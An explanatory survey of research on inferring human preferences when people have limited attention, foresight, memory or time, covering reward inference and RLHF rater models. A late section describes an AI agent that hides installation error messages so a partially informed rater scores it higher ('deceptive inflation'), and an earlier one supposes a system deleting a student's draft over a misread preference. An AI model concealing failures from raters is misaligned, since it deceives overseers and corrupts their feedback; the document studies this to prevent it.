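A person with limited attention may choose well among the options they notice and miss better ones. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

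How far such a mistake misleads an observer depends on the options it assumes. Suppose a shop sells packets of 100, 200 and 300 grams at the same price. A shopper who wants as many peanuts as possible overlooks the largest packet, compares the other two and buys 200 grams. The observer thinks it equally likely that the shopper wants more peanuts or fewer. With β = 1 and a value of 1 per 100 grams, positive or negative, it concludes:

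| Packets the observer thinks the shopper compared | Resulting chance that the shopper wants more peanuts |
|---|---|
| 100 and 200 grams (correct) | 73% |
| 100, 200 and 300 grams | 50% |
| 200 and 300 grams | 27% |

If all three packets are on the list, the purchase is no evidence either way, because the shopper seems to have rejected both a larger and a smaller packet. The observer concludes the opposite of the truth if only the two larger packets are listed, because the shopper then seems to have rejected only the larger one.

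Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, which contained lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person took the best route among those they had considered, and a robot inferred the person's rewards and acted on them. The researchers then measured how many points the robot lost compared with a robot that knew which routes the person had considered. There were 24 runs for each type of mistake:

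| Did the person consider the best route? | The robot's list of routes | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 | not stated |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 | not stated |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 | 24.7 |

A negative loss means the mistake helped. The median loss was zero for every type, so most mistakes made no difference. The large average loss in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, and the worst one accounts for half of the total. In these runs, the person took the best of several bad routes, but it was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to walk far and touch lava.

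The results in the first two rows are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must be. Swapping the two lists turns a case in which the robot's list is too short into one in which it is too long. The person takes the same route in both cases, so the robot gains in one exactly what it loses in the other. These mistakes are harmless on average only if both directions are equally common. An observer that overlooks limited attention mostly errs in one direction, by assuming that people considered more than they did.

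It is usually safer for the robot's list to be too long than too short. If the person considered at least two routes and the robot's list contains all of them, the chosen route beats at least one other on the list, so it can't look like the worst. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a long list. This protection fails when the person considered only one option, as with the shopper who noticed only the flashy packet or an employee who stays in a default pension fund without looking at any other.

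A robot can misjudge a person's preferences even if its list of the options they considered is only slightly too long. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and walked through lava instead. The robot lost 0.67 points by assuming that they had considered and rejected the safer route.

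Mistakes about a person's intentions can also be worse in one direction than the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan on people who either do a task or deliberately demonstrate it for a learner. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching always leads to worse performance than wrongly assuming that they are just doing the task.

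An observer can also underestimate what a person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical data may omit things a doctor could see at the time, which makes good decisions look like mistakes. Its method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions optimal. An observer that attributed every odd decision to limited thinking would misread these doctors too.

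### Simulated people as evidence

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward function, can introduce one bias at a time, and control what the observer assumes. This lets them show that a mistake is possible and trace its cause. How often real people would cause the same mistake depends on how closely they resemble the simulated ones, and these experiments didn't test that. Freedman and colleagues call their randomly chosen lists of options unrealistic, and Chan and colleagues ask for tests with real users.

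The biases in these simulations are also only loosely related to computational limits. Of Chan and colleagues' eight biases, only the short horizon directly limits how much a person calculates. Someone with unlimited computing power could still be optimistic or dislike losses. The environments have ten situations and two actions, so even perfect planning takes very little computation and nobody would need a shortcut. The results on short horizons support the premise that modeling a real limit makes inferences more accurate, but the results on the other biases provide little evidence for it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) comes closer to modeling computational limits because it derives its simulated people's errors from imperfect memory.

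Researchers could make simulated people more realistic by fitting them to human data. A model in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) reproduced 50 of 67 known effects from psychology experiments. It reproduced all 11 effects in exploration, but only 4 of 6 in planning and 9 of 13 in choices about risk and delay, two areas that matter more for value learning. Some of the effects it missed do not appear reliably in people either. Simulations that use language models have a similar weakness. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) finds that increasing model size improves simulations less on tasks where people differ widely or behave idiosyncratically.

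Researchers can also run tests with a known answer on real people by teaching them a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people to run a delivery van that earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and lost a little for each move. They collected 1,812 judgments from 50 people about which of two short drives was better. Because they knew the rewards, they could check which theory of human judgment best recovered them. They excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which is sensible but may also remove some of the people whose thinking is hardest to model. The test also shows how people pursue a goal researchers gave them, which may differ from how they pursue their own.

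A test with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway suggests that the choice of planner may matter less than Chan and colleagues' results imply. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared a standard method, which assumes that people plan all the way ahead, with one that lets their foresight vary from moment to moment. The new method raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers. Yet the two methods inferred similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of a single method agreed about as closely, at 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers.

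The difference may be small partly because these planners also estimate what lies beyond their horizon, while Chan and colleagues' short-sighted simulated people ignore it. The correlations don't show which set of rewards is closer to what the participants wanted. Better predictions wouldn't show this either, since a program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted them better than both methods, at 69% and 79%.

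## Inference methods that assume a limited planner

Several research groups have replaced Boltzmann rationality with planners with a particular weakness, such as poor self-control, a short search or a bad memory. If the argument's fourth premise is right, a system that assumes such a planner should recover people's preferences more accurately. Many of the studies measured something other than this accuracy, often how well the method predicts what people do next.

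### Temptation and false beliefs

The method of Evans and colleagues covers people who have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. It models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them would have behaved like the person observed.

Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 6, and divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. The café is five steps away. One donut shop is three steps away, and a second is four steps away, on the road to the café. The nearest donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the café 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the door of the second donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café, one step further on, is worth 10/2 = 5, so she goes into the donut shop.

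An observer who assumed steady discounting would have to treat this route as a mistake, since someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who knew Alice's formula and the value of the donut could conclude that the café is worth between 9 and 12 to her. If it were worth less than 9, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past the second one.

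Evans and colleagues tested the method on three walks by an invented person who ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by a long detour that avoided the tempting donut shop. The method gave a 59% chance that this person preferred the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting rated donuts as the more likely preference. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The two results are similar, but neither can be checked because the invented person has no real preference. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

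### Searching for a while, then acting

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. The modeled person explores possible sequences of actions, usually the most promising first, until a randomly chosen search budget runs out. They then carry out the best partial plan and search again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

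One test uses a maze with single-use keys and three gems behind locked doors. A player may use their only key on a door that brings them closer to the blue gem, then discover that they needed two other keys first. The mistake is permanent, but it makes sense for someone who wanted the blue gem and stopped planning too early.

The observer keeps a collection of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Every new action makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable. The observer extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, which saves a lot of computation.

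Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with a standard one that assumes Boltzmann rationality and plans for every goal in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a simulated player's actions. In the last column, the standard method knew the player's path beforehand and could concentrate its planning there:

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Standard method | Standard method, path known |
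|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the gem and server tasks, the standard method did no better than guessing, because its planning calculations were far from complete after 250,000 steps. Once it could plan properly, it did better than the limited planner in all four tasks. The limited planner's main advantage at this stage was therefore that it needed less computation. After a quarter of the actions, the limited planner was ahead in three of the four tasks, even when the standard method had access to the path.

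The method that assumes a limited planner also matched human judgments more closely. Eight people inferred goals from ten paths through the gem maze, and their answers correlated at 0.89 with that method's and 0.51 with the standard method's. When one player turned back to fetch a second key, the judges changed their guess to the blue gem. The standard method kept favoring the yellow one because it treats undoing an action as an ordinary slip.

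Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on games by five real players. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task, compared with 33% and 20% for random guessing. The comparison in the table used simulated players, so it doesn't show whether the standard method would have done worse than theirs with real ones.

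### Inferring how much someone computes

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* describes how to infer an agent's amount of computation along with its reward function. Suppose someone picks an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes to the blue star when the orange one is hidden deep in a maze. The orange star is no farther away than before, only harder to find. A limited search budget can explain the switch, but Boltzmann rationality can't, because its probabilities depend on how good an action is and not on how hard it is to work that out.

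For each action a in situation s, the method calculates

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

Bayes' rule requires a sum over planners, one for each budget b. Running every planner separately would be slow, so the method uses "anytime" procedures, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 moves ahead completes all the shorter searches along the way, so one run gives the predictions for all 20 budgets.

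| Task | What the method had to identify | Inferred budget | Best-known alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze | The next move | 44% | 20% |
| Describing colors | The color a speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Human chess | The next move | 44.17% | 43.77% |

The alternative was Boltzmann rationality in the first two tasks. In chess, it was a fixed-length search that varied how much players relied on their first impression of a move.

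The maze result is the least surprising because the simulated agents used the same planner that the method assumed. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly, and the paper attributes the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. So even under ideal conditions, the method learned how far the agents searched more accurately than what they wanted.

The color task used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game between real people, in which a speaker describes one of three colors and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is an even clearer purple. The budget is the number of times the speaker works through the question "what will the listener think I mean?" The speaker's goal, the intended color, is simple and was known to the researchers, so the task is a rare test of whether a method can recover real people's goals. Modeling the players' limits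 hardly helped. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty instead of by the players' skill, the method did slightly worse than Boltzmann rationality (82.7% against 83.5%).

The inferred budgets were still informative. The least successful pairs seemed to describe colors literally, without reasoning about the listener. In chess, the budgets rose with players' ratings, their opponents' ratings and the time available per move.

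### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

SC-AIRL, the method that Kim and colleagues tested on pedestrians and drivers, infers how far ahead people look in each situation. It trains four models of a person that share a reward function but add up rewards over different horizons. For pedestrians, the horizons are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and for drivers they range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Each model uses a learned estimate for everything beyond its horizon. Another program then learns from people's real choices how much weight to give each model in each situation.

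SC-AIRL raised predictive accuracy over the standard method from 0.549 to 0.647 for pedestrians and from 0.629 to 0.718 for drivers. A version with one fixed horizon reached 0.610 for pedestrians and 0.654 for drivers, so varying the horizon accounted for most of the improvement for drivers but less than half of it for pedestrians.

Yet the rewards SC-AIRL inferred were consistent with the standard method's, so a much better account of how people acted led to broadly similar conclusions about what they wanted. The inferred foresight also has weaknesses as a measure of individuals. Estimates of how much each driver's foresight changed near other cars were barely consistent across repeated training runs. More anxious pedestrians varied their foresight less, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance.

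### Planning with a simplified picture

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before they start planning. Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call such a simplified picture a construal. Their method infers it together with the reward function:

P(R, T′ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T′) · P(R, T′)

T′ is the person's belief about where each action leads, which may be wrong. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

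Suppose we see Alice choose the restaurant on two such days, then choose the bakery on a third day in a neighborhood where it is directly on the street. At first we think she is equally likely to prefer either, and equally likely to know or not know about unlocked buildings. She goes to her favorite place 95% of the time if she thinks she can reach both, and to the restaurant if she thinks the bakery is closed off. An observer who assumes she knows about the buildings calculates

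(0.05² × 0.95) / (0.05² × 0.95 + 0.95² × 0.05) = 5%

as the chance that she prefers the bakery. An observer who allows for both possibilities gets

(0.5 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 91%

The third day is decisive for the second observer, who can blame the first two on a door that Alice didn't notice.

Rane and colleagues found the same reversal with simulated people in three small mazes. When a person didn't know about the shortcuts and reached their preferred goal in only one maze, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, but the joint method inferred the right one. When the researchers showed the paths to 100 people, 70% inferred the right preference in this case, compared with 98 or 99% in the three easier cases. Human judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard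 method's, but across only four cases.

The paper also gives a limit on how much worse a system can do by ignoring construals:

difference in total reward ≤ γ · (largest reward) · (mismatch) / (1 − γ)²

The mismatch is the largest total difference, for any action, between the true and imagined probabilities of its outcomes. An overlooked door has a mismatch of 2, since the person is sure that they can't get through and in fact they can. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is then 180, which guarantees nothing because the values of two policies can't differ by more than 20. The formula does still show that the risk grows with the mismatch.

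### Forgetting what one has seen

*More Than Irrational* models people who act sensibly on faulty memories. A simulated person can look into a room to see an object, then has to walk down a hallway and turn towards the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object vanishes with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, a single memory survives five steps 8% of the time.

With perfect memory, the simulated person looks once and walks straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 they look at the object for longer, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes turn back in the hallway to check again. With no memory, they skip the room and guess. An observer who assumed the person had a good memory might think they kept returning to the room because they liked being there.

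After 100 observed steps, the method's estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average. An AI assistant could use this estimate to choose suitable help. It could leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful where to go. But the method started with the information that everyone wanted to reach the matching object. The study shows that a system can infer a limit when the goal is known, as it is in research on chess players, but leaves open whether a system could infer both the limit and the goal.

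### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

All these methods depend on someone choosing the right kind of limit. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might even delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

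Shah and colleagues tried training a neural network to act as the planner. Data alone can't separate the planner from the rewards, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational. When they assumed the person was close to rational, the network first learned to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted to the person.

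They tested the networks on 12 kinds of simulated people in mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. A score of 100% means a system acting on the inferred rewards earned as much of the person's true reward as possible. On average, the networks scored 90% when they could learn from tasks with known rewards, and 86% when they started out imitating a rational planner. Networks that had learned to imitate only a rational or only a Boltzmann-rational person scored 67% and 80%, respectively.

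But a neural network is an inexact planner. Shah and colleagues also ran an exact calculation that assumed people were almost perfectly rational:

| Simulated person | Exact calculation, assumed rational | Network trained on known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98% | 87% |
| Short-sighted | 88% | 81% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% |
| Random errors only | 9% | 91% |
| Short-sighted, with random errors | 83% | 96% |
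| Overconfident, with random errors | 9% | 79% |

The exact calculation did better than the network for every person who made no random errors, although its assumption was wrong for most of them. In these mazes, a biased person often ends up at the best square anyway, so identifying that square gives a system almost all the information it needs. The calculation failed badly for some people who made random errors, while the network performed well for them.

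Shah and colleagues conclude that the network lost much more by planning inexactly than it gained by learning people's biases, and they recommend a middle ground between learned and assumed planners. Their results are from 2019, and better networks would reduce the loss. The method would still need extra assumptions, since the network's score fell to 3% without the rational starting point.

### People who are still learning

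A fixed planner, whether learned or assumed, doesn't describe someone who is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that such a person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero, without assuming how the person learns. The observer can then guess that the person's latest choice is the best one, and the observer's total loss will be at most slightly larger than the person's.

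If a person's choices approach Boltzmann rationality over time, the observer can count how often they choose each option and infer rewards from the frequencies. Suppose a viewer's reward for a thriller is 2 higher than for a comedy, with β = 1. The viewer picks each genre equally often for the first 20 films, then picks thrillers 88% of the time. After 100 films, the observer estimates the difference at 1.4, because the frequencies still include the early exploration. After 1,000 films, the estimate is 1.9.

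These guarantees concern preferences directly, and they hold even if the observer doesn't know how the viewer explores. But they require a long record of a viewer whose tastes don't change.

### Better predictions do not mean better preferences

Shah and colleagues measured both how well each method predicted people's actions in new mazes and how well it recovered their rewards. For a rational person, the order of the methods reversed:

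| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Score of the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Network that started from a rational planner | 64% | 89% |
| Exact calculation, assumed rational | 26% | 98% |

The network trained from scratch could store the person's habits in its planner and leave the rewards almost meaningless, much like the indifferent explanation of Maya's snacks. The exact calculation's low accuracy is partly an artifact, because several actions were often equally good and it couldn't predict which one the person would take. Still, anyone who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have picked the network, whose inferred rewards were nearly worthless.

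The studies therefore differ greatly in how much they tell us about preferences:

| Study | Prediction of actions | Recovery of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Not the aim | Agreement with human judges |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Not the aim | True goal from a list, mostly simulated people |
| *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* | Simulated maze and human chess | Color a real speaker meant |
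| Kim and colleagues | Real pedestrians and drivers | Comparison with another method's rewards |
| Rane and colleagues | Not the aim | Preferred goal of simulated people |
| *More Than Irrational* | Not the aim | None: the goal was known |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated people | Rewards of simulated people |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Not the aim | Theorems |

The clearest successes in recovering preferences involve simulated people whose limits the researchers had designed. With real people, the evidence consists mainly of the color game, where modeling limits made almost no difference, and the five players in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests. So there is good evidence that what the fourth premise describes can happen, but little evidence that it usually does.

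A failed prediction is still useful evidence against a planner. If a model predicts that someone will walk past the donut shop and they keep going in, something in the model is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show whether it is the planner or the reward function. Researchers can find out by giving people a known goal, as in the gem game, and checking whether the method recovers it.

### What the inference itself costs

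To judge whether a reward function explains someone's behavior, an observer has to work out what a person with that reward function would do, which means solving a planning problem for each candidate. An observer who assumes that people plan perfectly has to solve each one perfectly. If planning for one goal is intractable, planning perfectly for every possible goal is at least as hard.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' server task, the standard method took five hours to prepare for 20 goals, and its answers were still guesses. Their limited planner took about six minutes. A planner that stops early takes little computation to simulate, so computational limits reduce the observer's work as well as the person's. This is one of the best practical reasons to assume them.

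Allowing for many different limits further increases the computation needed. SC-AIRL takes about four times as much computing time per training round as the standard method, because it trains a separate policy for each of four horizons. Memory limits require even more computation, because the observer has to consider everything the person might have forgotten. The exact calculation in *More Than Irrational* takes on the order of |S|ᵗ · t! steps for |S| situations and t moments, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for 20 situations and 10 moments. The paper's method instead tracks a sample of possible memories, and needs about 200,000 steps with a sample of 1,000.

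These shortcuts reduce the work for each candidate goal, but there may also be too many candidates to check. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) studied a standard model in which an observer sees a series of actions and looks for the most probable combination of goals behind them. They proved that finding this combination is NP-hard in general, then asked which restrictions would make it tractable.

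Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, explain that the results imply inference is fast if the person pursues few goals at once and each goal has few possible values. Someone cooking dinner might have three goals (the dish, the number of guests and the time to serve it), with five possibilities for each. An observer can check all 5³ = 125 combinations. If there are 30 goals that the person might or might not be pursuing, there are about a billion combinations. Three goals with 1,000 possibilities each also give a billion.

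Seeing fewer actions is not known to make the problem tractable. One action can serve many goals, so someone who puts a pan on the stove could still have any of the billion combinations in mind.

### Why people find it easy

Even 18-month-old children can tell what an adult was trying to do when the adult fails, and will offer to help. This would be very surprising if people solved the general problem of goal inference. Similarly, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) suggest that the features of a situation that make a model of communication tractable may explain why people understand each other so quickly.

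The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki proposes that culture supplies such features, because people imitate each other, teach their children and enforce norms, which makes their behavior easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel checked which of these effects would make inference tractable. Habits and conventions that lead people to pursue only a few goals at a time would, provided each goal also has few possible values. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known cultural mechanism that would limit those values, and suggest that researchers look for one. Sharing most intentions isn't enough, because the shared set can still be enormous, and neither are rituals that reduce the number of actions.

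People's success therefore doesn't show that there is a fast general method machines could copy. Their success may depend on familiar situations, where an observer can dismiss nearly all possible goals without considering them. Faster computers would help only a little, as in the pizza toppings example.

The methods in this field avoid the problem by starting from a short list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer chose among at most 20 goals, and Rane and colleagues' between two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people pursue are "easily infinite", and suggest building complex goals out of simpler ones. Until a system can do that, its designers have to decide which goals it will consider. If they leave out what a person wants, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed goals, and the system can become very confident in a wrong one.

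## Preference ratings from people with limited time and attention

Most preference inference happens in RLHF, which trains language models on human raters' choices between two answers. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to these choices, and the language model learns to write answers with high scores. Raters have limited time, and an answer can be long, technical or wrong in a way that is hard to spot.

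Reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. Developers can leave β out because it only changes the scale of the scores. The formula is also easy to run backwards:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

If 73% of raters choose A, its score is 1 higher than B's. If they split evenly, the two answers get the same score.

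### A rater who seldom checks

Suppose answer A is correct and plain, and answer B is polished but wrong. All the raters want correct answers, but they check the facts only 30% of the time. Otherwise they choose B, because it looks better. They therefore choose A 30% of the time, and the fitted difference in score is

ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

The language model learns to write answers like B, which none of the raters wanted. More ratings of the same kind only narrow the margin of error, from about ±0.43 with 100 ratings to about ±0.04 with 10,000. Changing β doesn't help either, because no positive value makes the fitted difference favor A. At β = 0.5, for example, the difference is −1.69.

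Now suppose the developers suspect that raters skip some checks, but don't know how many. Each row of this table fits the ratings perfectly:

| Assumed share of comparisons that raters check | Share of checked comparisons in which they chose A | Inferred score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | Positive, with no upper limit |
| 40% | 75% | +1.10 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

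A more realistic model of the rater therefore helps only if the developers can find out how often raters check.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a general version of this result. Borrowing from economic models of costly attention, Xing writes the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A as

η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better the rater would find A after full consideration, β is how much attention this comparison gets, and η is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its format. Developers get one number from each comparison but have three unknowns, so they can fit any set of scores to the ratings by choosing η and β to match. An even split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way that raters overlooked, but the Bradley-Terry model always treats the answers as about equally good.

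Low attention makes ratings much less informative even when it doesn't bias people towards the wrong answer. Suppose the real difference between two answers is 1, and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 4 ratings when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1, and no number of ratings is enough when β is 0.

### When the majority is right and the ranking is wrong

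Attention that varies between comparisons can distort the scores even if most raters choose the better answer in each one. In an example of Xing's, three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. C's flaw is easy to see next to B but not next to A, so raters choose B over C 88% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time. They also choose A over B 60% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A even though most raters preferred A to B.

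Human preference ratings do not always follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which how often A beats B and how often B beats C determine how often A should beat C. Xing looked for violations of this rule in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where chance was its only cause (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for programming questions, which may take more attention to judge.

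Xing doesn't conclude that inattention caused the inconsistency, since combining votes from different people on different prompts can have the same effect. The inconsistency was also small. Consistent votes would not have shown that the raters judged the answers correctly, because raters who seldom check answers and always prefer the more polished one could fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly while ranking every answer in the wrong order.

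### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also be unable to see what matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened and gives a Boltzmann-rational rating based on that belief.

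Suppose a rater values a failed installation at −3, a failure that the agent concealed at −5, and no attempt at 0. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a concealed failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried. To this rater, a silent log is worth

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

which is better than the −3 for an error message. A system that assumes the rater saw everything will learn to conceal failures. Only a rater who thinks concealment is more than 60% likely would prefer the error message.

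Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent gives up something of value to reassure the rater. For example, it may fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and not on chance, any behavior that is best according to the ratings but isn't actually best must involve at least one of these problems.

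Knowing what the rater believes can help. In four small tests with a simulated rater, the standard method never learned the best behavior, while a method given the rater's beliefs learned it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one success to luck, because the ratings did not determine which behavior was best. In the example with the log, the rating of −1 gives only the average value of the two things the rater thinks may have happened. When the ratings do determine the best behavior, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, which is a more favorable result than Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong planners.

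Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs using a few features the rater cares about. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. With a model of the raters' beliefs, a system could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to what the hand actually did.

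A rater who cares about correctness and polish might give 5 points to a polished answer that they wrongly believe is correct, and 4 points to a plain answer that they rightly believe is correct. Correctness is therefore worth 4 points to them and polish 1, so the polished answer, which is wrong, deserves 1 point. This calculation works because the rater's beliefs about the two answers differ. If the rater thought that every polished answer was correct and every plain one wrong, the ratings would show only the combined value of the two features. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

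Their work is theoretical, and they concede that nobody has a list of the features people use. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide one, but they leave testing this to future research.

### Judging results or judging decisions

Raters who compare longer sequences of actions may judge how well things turned out or how good the decisions were. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2, pays out $1 on average, and happens to win $1,000. Judged by results, buying it was $998 better than not buying it. Judged as a decision, it was $1 worse. The first standard adds up the rewards in a sequence, and the second adds up its regret, which is how far each action fell short of the best one available:

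regret = Σ [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

V(s) is the value of the situation under the best choices, and Q(s, a) is the value of the action taken.

Knox and colleagues compared the two standards using the judgments they had collected about short drives in a delivery van. Regret predicted people's judgments better, and the rewards inferred with it led to better driving. They also proved that with unlimited data, regret recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies, while adding up rewards can fail to do so. But *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that adding up rewards was still the dominant assumption.

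The more accurate model is harder for raters to apply because judging regret requires knowing the best possible action, which can be intractable to work out. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at this where they lack expertise. For most language models, the choice of preference model hardly matters because raters compare single answers, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out. It matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

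### What response times add

Ratings usually record what someone chose but not how long they took. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with boundaries at ½ for one answer and −½ for the other. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts towards the better answer at a speed v, the difference in reward between the two answers, with random noise added.

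This version predicts the same choices as Bradley-Terry, but it also predicts how long they take:

| Difference in reward (v) | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a difference of 3 from a difference of 6, because raters almost always agree in both cases, but the times differ by almost half. Since the evidence moves at an average speed of v, we can estimate v by dividing the evidence's average end point by the average time. At v = 3, the average end point is 0.95 × ½ − 0.05 × ½ = 0.45 and the average time is 0.15, so the estimate is 0.45 / 0.15 = 3.

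*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to learn preferences faster. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the usual method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if response times are used too. Their experiments with preferences between images support the theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* finds that a system that has learned from many kinds of rater can't reliably adapt to a new kind from choices alone, but can if it also has response times.

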